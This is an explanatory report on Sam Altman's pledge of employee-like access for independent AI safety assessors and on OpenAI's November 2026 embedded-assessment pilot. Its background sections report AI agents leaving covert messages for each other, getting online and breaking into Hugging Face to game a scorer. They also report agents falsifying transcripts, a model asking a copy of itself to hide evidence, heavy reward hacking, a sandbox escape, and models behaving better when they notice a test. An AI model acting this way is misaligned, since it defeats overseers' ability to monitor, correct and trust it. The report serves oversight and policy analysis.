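# Sam Altman's pledge of employee-like access and OpenAI's November 2026 assessment pilot

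## How outside safety testing of AI models worked before the pledge

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release, and some let outsiders test them too. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has let outsiders test its models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. On 12 September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent assessors "employee-like access" to the company (Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot in which people from four outside organisations examine parts of its safety work from the inside (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Many AI safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

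An assessor, in this context, is a person from an outside organisation who examines a company's models or safety work. An embedded assessment is one that assessors carry out inside the company, on its internal systems, without being its employees. The four organisations in the pilot do rather different work:

- Apollo Research studies scheming, which its founder, Marius Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, describes as models knowingly deceiving people to pursue goals of their own.
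- METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, measures what models can do unaided and has piloted risk assessments with five large AI developers.
- Transluce, by its own description in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, is a nonprofit research lab that studies how models behave and builds tools for doing so.
- Goodfire is an interpretability company: it analyses the computations inside a model as well as the text that comes out.

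### From training to release

A developer builds a model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. In later reinforcement learning runs, the model attempts tasks (such as repairing a program), a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model towards behaviour that scored well. The full record of one attempt is called a rollout. It usually includes a chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers or acts, which is often the best evidence of why the model acted as it did. The developer also saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, so that researchers can compare the model halfway through training with the final version.

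Scoring has a well-known weakness that researchers call reward hacking. A model can cheat and still get full marks from the grader, and training then reinforces the cheating.

Before releasing a model to the public, and sometimes instead of releasing it, a company has its own staff use it to write code and run experiments. This is called internal deployment. An internally deployed model may have fewer safeguards than the versions customers use, and it may have access to the company's computers.

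Outside assessors used to come in near the end of a model's development. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes past outside testing as mostly done through external interfaces before deployment. Assessors sent prompts to a model from their own computers and studied the replies. They sometimes received a model before it was finished. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI answered that assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. But these were all versions of a model being prepared for public release.

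### OpenAI's three forms of outside testing

OpenAI described its external testing in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, published in November 2025. The main form was independent evaluation, in which an outside team applied its own methods to one area of risk and reached its own conclusion. For GPT-5, the areas included offensive hacking, planning laboratory work, long stretches of autonomous activity, and scheming. OpenAI supplied early checkpoints, some of its own test results, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards, so that assessors could measure the underlying ability. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, which matters for catching sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) because it may not be detectable from the answer alone.

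OpenAI used methodology review when outsiders could not realistically run the experiment themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to help with biological or cyber attacks. It did the worst-case retraining itself, then spent several weeks showing assessors the rollouts and the method and collecting their recommendations. It adopted some recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

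In expert probing, specialists tested the model on problems from their own field. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel of experts worked through biological scenarios they had devised, using a version that refused no requests, and scored how much real help it gave.

By default, OpenAI gave assessors access to models it planned to release, and gave more access only when a particular test required it. Assessors signed confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI approved what they published. None of the three forms of outside testing covered how OpenAI's staff used models internally, or whether the company's monitoring would detect a misbehaving model.

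A June 2026 test gives some idea of what this kind of access could yield. METR (2026) examined GPT-5.6 Sol using the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, raw chains of thought, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended heavily on how cheating was counted, ranging from about 11 hours if it counted as failure to more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure robust.

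METR did, however, find the cheating reassuring, because misbehaviour this open suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It worried about later models that showed less misbehaviour, because a low count could mean either that training had fixed the problem or that it had taught the model to evade the monitors. METR wrote that the correct explanation is "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", since doing so takes deep access to internal systems.

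### METR's Frontier Risk Report

A month earlier, METR had published a broader assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It covered companies rather than a single model, and its schedule did not depend on a product launch. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal models with METR, including raw chains of thought, and gave it non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which confidential facts METR could disclose, and it wrote a public report that none of them could veto.

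METR examined whether AI agents (models that act on their own, using software tools) could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that internal agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it hard to shut down. METR expected that to change within months.

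This improved on release testing because it covered the models that companies were using internally. The evidence was still mostly what the companies chose to share, although METR also drew on an embedded exercise at Anthropic that looked for weaknesses. Any participant could withdraw without any announcement before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement calls, such as which redactions to contest.

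### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and data, though no human had told them to.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in reinforcement learning runs that the company started in May and June for several research models it did not plan to release. Many of the agents in those runs were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some found ways to leave each other messages on a shared internal server, and later to get online. An internal team saw signs of this in late May. When the server failed in early July, the people leading the security response did not know about the messages or realise what they meant. They repaired the server, and tests of the models' hacking ability resumed.

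Within days the agents had a new message board. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible test tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They were trying to get round a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not perform. OpenAI discovered the activity through its own alarms on 19 July, about a week after the break-in.

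Release testing could not have caught the model that did most of this, because it was never up for release. OpenAI calls it a research prototype in its technical report, and outside testers would have had no final checkpoint to test and no launch date to work toward. The behavior also arose among large numbers of agents sharing one server, during training and then during internal tests that ran without the safeguards OpenAI puts around its public products. An outside assessor who sends prompts to a finished model does not see those conditions.

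GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in the break-in, and METR had tested it only weeks earlier. METR reported that the model cheated more than any other public model it had run on the same setup, and OpenAI told METR that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. The release test therefore detected the model's disposition to misbehave, but it could not show what hundreds of agents with that disposition would do together on OpenAI's own machines.

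The investigation that followed was an early example of embedded work. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, which shared more than a thousand transcripts with them and invited them back twice when they had questions or found gaps in the data. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the company's own handling of the incident and the earlier episodes in training, where the behaviour started.

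### The case against testing only the final checkpoint

On 29 September 2026, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It concluded that assessors need to work inside the company with access equivalent to an employee's. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, had already suggested testing at intervals throughout a model's life, including during training. Apollo gave three reasons why late testing falls short, some stronger than others.

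Apollo's best-supported point is that serious harm can arise during internal deployment. Its examples are dramatic, such as a model that starts a rogue deployment or corrupts the training of its successor, but milder cases are already on record. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published by OpenAI, describes an internal model built to work for very long periods. The model was told to post some results only on the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated computer meant to contain it, and published them on a public website. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed this sort of behaviour, and the company suspended access to the model until it had built better ones. A shorter test by outsiders would probably have missed it too. However, OpenAI's own monitoring found the problem, and the company took the episode as support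 for limited, monitored use. The case shows that internal use needs monitoring, but it would take a further argument to show that outsiders must do some of it.

Apollo also argued that risk depends on a company's procedures as much as on the model. OpenAI accepts at least part of this, having written that an agent's performance depends on its environment and the software around it as well as on the model. When OpenAI reran hacking tests after the July incident with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, it found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had invested heavily in monitoring chains of thought, but had not switched the monitors on for the tests involved in the incident. By its own estimate, its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Outside testers could not have found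 that gap by prompting a finished model, but they might have found it with a good questionnaire. METR had asked four companies about their monitoring without placing staff inside them, so Apollo's argument supports giving testers information about procedures, and supports giving them a presence inside the company only if its answers need checking.

The remaining reason is evaluation awareness, which means that models can tell they are being tested and behave better as a result. Apollo Research (2026) had warned in May that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in tests and act differently afterwards. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, put the rate of such awareness at 1 to 2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Those figures are a year old, and the experimental result reported with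 them is more informative. Covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed the awareness and fell when they added it.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens any test, including one that assessors run inside OpenAI. Embedding assessors there adds access to records of ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Even those records need to be read with care. The agents in July knew they were being tested and behaved worse as a result, because they were trying to outwit the scorer. Some worked out how to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

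A practical objection to outside assessment, which Apollo Research concedes, is that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can learn. At OpenAI, even the staff who saw warning signs in May did not get them to the people who needed to act, and it would be optimistic to assume that a few assessors would have done better. Apollo replies that spotting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that an outside group can pool those skills and apply them at several developers. Apollo says this works only if such reviews become the norm, and that a one-off arrangement with a single cooperative company would not be enough.

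## The September pledge and whether OpenAI still stands by it

Altman made the pledge in a post on X on Saturday 12 September 2026, replying to an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The blogger Manton Reece quoted the post the same day in *Pacing the frontier* (2026). Altman agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. "Committing to having independent evaluators with employee-like access is a great idea," he wrote, "and we will do the same." He added that OpenAI would have "more to share soon".

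Altman's one-sentence pledge refers to Amodei's commitment, so what OpenAI is committed to doing depends partly on what Amodei had just proposed.

### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's pledge

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should slow the rate at which they make models more capable so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Companies could keep training models under his proposal, but they would take long enough to make them safe and to let outsiders confirm it.

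He proposed that each frontier company first let outside assessors work inside it. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. A company can take only the first of these steps alone. To agree on speed, competitors would have to discuss how fast they build, which may break competition law. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver from Washington to permit such talks.

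The assessors matter to the rest of the plan because a company that agrees to slow down needs a way to prove that it has. Amodei wrote that they should have "ongoing, employee-like access", and named METR as an example of a suitable organisation. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, and report incidents. They would also help assess alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) in the training process as well as in finished models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. According to Constantin, Anthropic's version gave assessors desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found.

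Amodei cited banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The comparison is useful, but it makes a voluntary scheme sound a little stronger than it is, because bank supervisors have legal authority and Anthropic's assessors are there at its invitation.

Altman replied within a day and took on a specific obligation. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, replied too, but Constantin quoted his post as only "Dario is right".

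Altman was already under some pressure over outside scrutiny. On 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) had written to OpenAI about its rogue agents and asked, among other things, whether the company had restricted what METR and Redwood could see in their audit. Many of OpenAI's staff also wanted a slower pace, and 394 signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Two days after the post, Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) quoted Altman as saying that the shift towards safety would have a downside but was worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies.

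### What the post promises and what it leaves open

Altman pledged that the assessors would be independent and that their access would resemble an employee's. He used the plural, so a single assessor would not be enough, but he gave no number. He did not name any organisations or list the systems the assessors could use. Nor did he say who would choose the topics or what the assessors could publish. He also gave no date for the access to begin, since "soon" referred only to further news.

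The text Reece quoted does not contain the word "ongoing" either, although some accounts of the promise include it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, used it in an October letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They urged the company to follow through on Altman's commitment to "ongoing, employee-like access", which is Amodei's phrase.

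Whether the slip matters depends on what "the same" means. Altman might have been referring only to the words in his own sentence, in which case he promised nothing about duration. He might instead have meant that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge, which was explicitly ongoing. The second reading is more natural because he was answering Amodei's essay, borrowed its most distinctive phrase and offered no definition of his own. Even so, it would be unreasonable to hold OpenAI to every detail of how Anthropic carried out its pledge, such as the laptops. "Ongoing" is a fair inference from the post, but it should be presented as an inference.

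Altman praised a specific kind of access and added "we will do the same", which led people to expect that access from OpenAI. A lawyer for OpenAI could try a much narrower reading, because the thing Altman called a great idea was, grammatically, "committing". On that reading, he may have announced only that OpenAI would make a commitment later, on terms it had yet to write. But Constantin reported that two of the largest AI companies had now agreed a common commitment, and Korbak and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI when Altman posted, called the pledge a public commitment too.

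Altman promised nothing on several points, so the pilot cannot break his pledge on those. The pledge used a plural, which four organisations satisfy, and two months is acceptably "soon". The dispute is over whether the access is employee-like and, to a lesser degree, how long it lasts.

### The White House accord

OpenAI took on a second commitment 17 days later, on 29 September, when President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies had signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord is broader than its name suggests. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

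Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported the accord's terms for the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Each company would put "robust internal controls" in place and work with an "independent external auditor", who would assess whether those controls were working. A board committee at each company would then evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for OpenAI.

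The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the resulting deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. No deadline applies to the auditor's work. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

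The table compares the accord, as the press described it, with the two September pledges.

| | Anthropic's pledge | Altman's post | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | A team of embedded outsiders | "Independent evaluators" | An external auditor |
| Access | Employee-like | Employee-like | No standard reported |
| Duration | Ongoing | Unstated | No term reported |
| Task | Check safety practices and commitments, report incidents, help assess alignment | Unstated | Assess whether internal controls work |
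| Who sees the findings | Assessors may publish | Unstated | A board committee |
| Timing | Immediate commitment | "More to share soon" | Company to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |

The accord is clearly weaker on access than Altman's post. An auditor could meet its terms by reading documents and interviewing a few managers, much as a financial auditor might, without opening a training log. A company could also choose what to call a control and have the auditor check only that.

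In other respects the accord is stronger. It sets a deadline and requires somebody on the board to read what the auditor writes. The auditor's task may also be broader than that of the pilot's assessors, who each work on a particular topic, because a company's internal controls may cover everything from security to the release of new models. A company could keep either the accord or the pledge while breaking the other, so evidence that OpenAI is meeting one does not show whether it is meeting both.

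### What force the commitments have

Altman's post probably has no legal force, because no assessor was a party to it and its terms are too vague for a court to enforce. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The accord's text says it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

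In practice the accord is harder to ignore than Altman's post, which set no deadline. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the accord's deadlines, and the White House has published them. If OpenAI has no external auditor on 1 January, journalists and officials will be able to see that it missed one.

The post does put OpenAI's reputation at stake, particularly with the people it wants to hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Altman's quick reply in September fits that account. But a company can easily match a rival's announcement, and candidates will find it much harder to compare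 what assessors can read at each company than to compare announcements.

The only legally enforceable terms are probably those in OpenAI's agreements with the four pilot organisations. OpenAI owes these obligations to the assessors, and the public cannot enforce them. If OpenAI gives Apollo everything listed in their agreement, it will have met its contractual obligations, even if the list falls short of employee-like access.

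Amodei, who heads a competing company, now wants to put embedded assessors into law. His November essay proposes US legislation with five elements, including embedded assessors, risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the pace of development. If it passed, the dispute would be about whether OpenAI complied with the law rather than what Altman meant.

### What OpenAI said in November

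OpenAI announced the pilot on 16 November. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, points out that the company presented the pilot as a way to honor the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the claim about the accord is plausible.

The announcement also described access differently. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", chosen according to "what each evaluation needs". These include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, far more than outside testers used to get. But the principle is the one OpenAI described in 2025, when it gave assessors extra access only if a particular test required it.

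At a conference the same day, Altman said an outside opinion on safety work was "going to be increasingly important and valuable", according to NPR. He did not mention access in the remark NPR quoted.

Two other OpenAI employees responded to criticism over the following days. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's frontier assurance work, wrote on X that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use, selected for their importance to "key, relevant and timely safety claims". Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that OpenAI expected "to deepen these relationships over time". Neither, as quoted, described the pilot as employee-like access or named such access as the goal. In December OpenAI and the other signatories set dates for the accord, but these concerned the external auditor and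 did not change the September pledge.

### Whether OpenAI has dropped the pledge

The critics and OpenAI mostly disagree about what the company intends to do next. Hardly anyone maintains that the pilot already delivers what Altman described. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal Slack. Ahmad defended the pilot by saying that OpenAI had chosen the most important things to show them, which does not contradict Von Arx's complaint.

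Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, believes that OpenAI has abandoned the promise. He called Altman's post "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He objects to the form of the arrangement as well as the amount of access, arguing that assessors who come in "to do a specific job" cannot do what embedded auditing is for. This is a serious point, because someone investigating one agreed question may miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

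Korbak's view deserves consideration because he was METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation and saw how the company dealt with outside assessors. But his inside knowledge ends with his dismissal in early October, and he had reason to expect the worst. The October letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors "much more limited access and scope". OpenAI has not ended its work with METR, which is one of the four organisations in the pilot. The warning about limited access looks more accurate, although nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI had planned anything broader before the dismissals.

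Mowshowitz is more cautious. He welcomes the pilot and approves of the organisations OpenAI chose, but says the terms do not meet Altman's commitment. He takes the missing reference to the pledge as a sign that OpenAI is retreating from it, though he hopes he is wrong and that the pilot will lead to something fuller.

The omission is some evidence that OpenAI no longer stands by the pledge, though it falls well short of proof. It may be innocent, since a company will naturally cite a formal accord with the White House ahead of a post on social media. But OpenAI must have known that readers would compare the pilot with Altman's words, and if employee-like access were still the aim, it could easily have said so. Raila had another chance when NPR asked about the gap, but the answer NPR printed was about deepening relationships.

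Signing the accord did not release OpenAI from the promise it had made two weeks earlier. Anthropic signed the accord too, and Amodei still treats Anthropic's September pledge as a separate commitment that the company has begun to carry out, even though he wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps". OpenAI could reply that the accord has replaced the pledge, and that one industry-wide commitment is better than several individual ones.

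The best evidence for the company's account is that it called the pilot a first phase from the beginning. It has also reached a preliminary agreement with METR on a further assessment of its monitoring, so at least one of the relationships is likely to continue. Starting small is reasonable when outsiders will be handling unreleased models and source code, and a company new to this might well want to learn from a few limited projects. The account's weakness is that "deepen" has no endpoint, so OpenAI could hold a second and third phase, each a little more generous than the last, without ever providing the access Altman promised.

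On present evidence, OpenAI has neither kept the pledge nor openly withdrawn it. Its wording since September suggests it may be backing away from the pledge, because every description of the pilot ties access to a particular task.

### Telling a delay from a retreat

Some events that OpenAI may point to in the coming months would not show whether it still stands by the pledge. Hiring an external auditor by 31 December would meet a deadline under the accord, but the accord has no reported requirement for employee-like access. Adding a fifth or sixth organisation on the present terms would widen the pilot without giving assessors more access. A critical report from one of the assessors would be good evidence of independence but not of employee-like access, because an assessor can reach harsh conclusions from a narrow set of records.

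A change in the default would be much more informative. OpenAI currently starts from an agreed question and works out what an assessor needs to answer it. If the next agreements instead gave assessors the general access of a safety researcher and listed the exceptions, that would be strong evidence that the pilot was a step toward employee-like access. An agreement with no fixed end, or one that let assessors follow a lead beyond their written scope, would also be strong evidence.

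A public statement would also help if Altman said that employee-like access is still the goal, defined it, and gave a date. Without the definition and the date, he would only be repeating the September post. If OpenAI instead began to describe the current task-by-task arrangement as employee-like, it would be giving up the promise.

The end of the pilot will be a natural time to judge whether OpenAI still stands by the pledge. Apollo's team is due to work inside OpenAI for four months, so if it started when OpenAI announced the pilot, it would finish around the middle of March 2027. By then, six months will have passed since Altman's post, and OpenAI will have some experience of what goes wrong when outsiders work on its systems. If it renews the arrangement on much the same terms and still gives no date for anything broader, outsiders will have good reason to conclude that it has dropped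 the pledge.

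## What employee-like access means in practice

Altman did not define "employee-like access", and the phrase is vague because employees in different roles, such as a receptionist and the head of research, have different access. The natural comparison for an assessor is a safety researcher, whose job is to look for faults in the company's models and in how it handles them. GovAI describes employee-like access as covering a developer's "internal systems, staff, and documentation", which is a useful start but doesn't specify how much of each an assessor should get.

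The pilot's own assessors think "employee-like access" is a meaningful standard. Transluce wrote that its access at OpenAI was "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research made a similar concession by using the word "towards" in the title of *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

### What a safety researcher can do

Suppose a safety researcher notices that a model's scores on one kind of task have jumped overnight. She can find the grader's code and read the rollouts to see whether the model is cheating. She can search old messages to find out whether another team has seen the problem, and ask a colleague she has never worked with why the grader works the way it does. If she suspects the cheating began earlier, she can query an older checkpoint and run an experiment on it. She can do all of this without having planned it in advance, and she will still be there next month to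 check whether the fix worked or just taught the model to cheat less visibly.

An outside assessor doing that job needs much the same material. For an assessment of a single training run, Apollo Research lists intermediate checkpoints, rollouts, the environments in which the model attempted its tasks, the reward signals and the fine-tuning data. Apollo also wants to examine how the developer responded to warning signs. Evidence of that is harder to hand over, because no single file contains it and much of it may be in messages and people's memories.

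In the Hugging Face incident, an assessor who had every rollout but no contact with staff could have learned what the agents did without learning why the early warning led to no action. Speaking more generally about interviews, Sydney Von Arx told NPR that employees "tell you what you're missing".

Employee-like access can fairly be read to mean that assessors start with a safety researcher's general permissions and the company has to justify each exception. It cannot mean unlimited access, because employees do not see everything either. Companies restrict some projects to small groups, and METR shares details of unreleased models only with the staff researchers directly involved.

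### Sound reasons for refusing an outsider

The most obvious reason is security, since an outside organisation gives attackers one more place to steal from. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents of its own this year. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up a substantial bill in credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses.

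Although that is a good reason not to send unreleased models to METR, it is a weak reason to keep METR's staff from working on OpenAI's computers. GovAI lists stronger security controls as an advantage of embedding assessors. A company can forbid anyone to copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and still let assessors use the model as much as they like on company machines.

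Privacy justifies some narrower exceptions. Assessors rarely need to know about a colleague's pay or medical leave, and customers' conversations with ChatGPT deserve protection from outsiders and most employees. But a company can protect this information without closing its whole messaging system, by leaving out private messages and opening the channels where people discuss training and incidents.

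Trade secrecy is a harder objection to judge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Its solution was to show such material to assessors and have them report evidence and conclusions. On that reasoning, trade secrecy limits what assessors can publish much more than what they can read. The objection has more force against an assessor that also works with competitors, as METR does, because its staff will remember what they read. Anthropic accepted that risk and let METR see its figures on training compute this autumn.

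The table applies these reasons to each part of the researcher's job.

| What the researcher can do | Sound reason to limit an outsider | What would still be employee-like |
|---|---|---|
| Search code and documents | Passwords, security plans, legal advice | General search, with a list of what it leaves out |
| Read internal messages | Personal and personnel matters | Work channels on training, testing and incidents |
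| Query models | Theft, or misuse of a model without safeguards | Use on company machines, with logging |
| Run experiments | Cost, or disruption of a live training run | A compute budget and separate copies of models |
| Ask any colleague | Demands on staff time | Direct contact, which the colleague may decline |
| Follow an unexpected lead | Customers' data, business unrelated to safety | Freedom to pursue anything relevant to safety |
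| Stay | A serious breach of confidentiality | No fixed end, and removal only for a stated cause |

Hardly any of these reasons justifies withholding an item completely. A company that shares no internal messages at all, for example, needs a better argument than that its work is generally sensitive.

### Written standards and OpenAI's claim that none exist

OpenAI told NPR in November that there were no standards for embedded assessments. By then several organisations had published proposals. Six days after Altman's post, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They welcomed the companies' calls for embedding, citing Altman's post among them. GovAI published its recommendations three days later, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026)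 followed on 30 September.

| | AI Evaluator Forum's letter | GovAI | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to assess | Models, serious incidents, and the company's training, deployment, oversight and safeguards | At least the monitoring of internal agents, their permissions and security controls, and model alignment | Loss of control through scheming |
| What to publish | Methods, findings, the nature of the access and the terms | Detailed reports at least every quarter | Whether the developer's safety claims hold up |
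| What else it takes | Several independent organisations with full editorial control | Continuous assessment and a clear route for escalating concerns | Enough access and resources, and findings that affect the company's decisions |

The letter sets a demanding test of independence. A company should not own or govern its assessors or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find. The signatories also want companies to encourage assessors to report disagreements with each other or with company staff. These reports would be valuable because two competent teams can read the same transcripts differently.

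In Apollo's proposal, the most distinctive, the developer makes specific claims about safety and the assessor tries to verify or falsify them. Whether this is narrower than employee-like access depends on the form of the claims, which the company chooses. If a company claims that no model has tried to undermine its oversight, one counterexample anywhere in the company would refute it, so testing the claim seriously requires a wide search. Checking a claim that a model passed a certain set of tests would require little more than the results.

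Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had already written in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not usually make the structured, standardised claims about risk that assessors could test in this way, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to seize control. A good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to do well on the test. She thinks the science is not yet advanced enough to justify talk of "auditing".

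If a standard must be accepted by the industry and enforced, OpenAI is right that none exists. It could fairly cite Cotra in support, as well as Apollo, which called its principles a "minimal starting point", and GovAI, which used much the same words.

But the AI Evaluator Forum has also published a document that it does call a standard, AEF-1, which sets out minimum operating conditions for outside assessments. On 13 November, five days before NPR printed OpenAI's statement, Transluce, one of the company's assessors, announced that it would use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work in the pilot.

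OpenAI had also published principles for third-party assessments, which Apollo Research linked to in September. The company can consistently have principles for outside assessment in general and believe that embedded assessment has no standards yet. The same distinction applies to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that OpenAI helped to found. A year before anybody promised employee-like access, it described how its member companies use third-party assessments "where appropriate" to complement their internal teams' work.

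The gap Cotra describes is mainly in how to measure danger. It is a good reason for assessors to be modest in their conclusions and for a company to expect its first attempts to go badly in places. It has little bearing on permissions, because a company can decide whether an assessor may read internal messages or email an engineer without a settled science of scheming. If anything, immature methods strengthen the case for broad access, because assessors who do not yet know which evidence matters cannot list it in advance.

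### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic has already tried something close to what Altman described. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), which drew on TechCrunch's reporting, and Anthropic gave them company equipment and workspace in its offices.

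The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) that METR's team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. This is a much better definition than "employee-like" alone because it specifies which employees' access to compare against. Anyone at the company could check it by comparing the two teams' permissions. Amodei pledged ongoing access in September, and by early December METR had had access for about seven weeks.

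*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its risk analysis without Anthropic's consent. EconoTimes adds that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

This was a real change from the earlier terms, which still governed a review that METR published five days after the announcement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of that report, and Anthropic had the right to block the review's publication. It did not use that right or redact anything. Still, when a company can block a review, readers have to wonder whether it has blocked others.

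Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as assessors, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. She has a point, since assessors with full access could still run a poor experiment.

### What METR reported in November

METR's best-known work at Anthropic so far is its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though it used free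 access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

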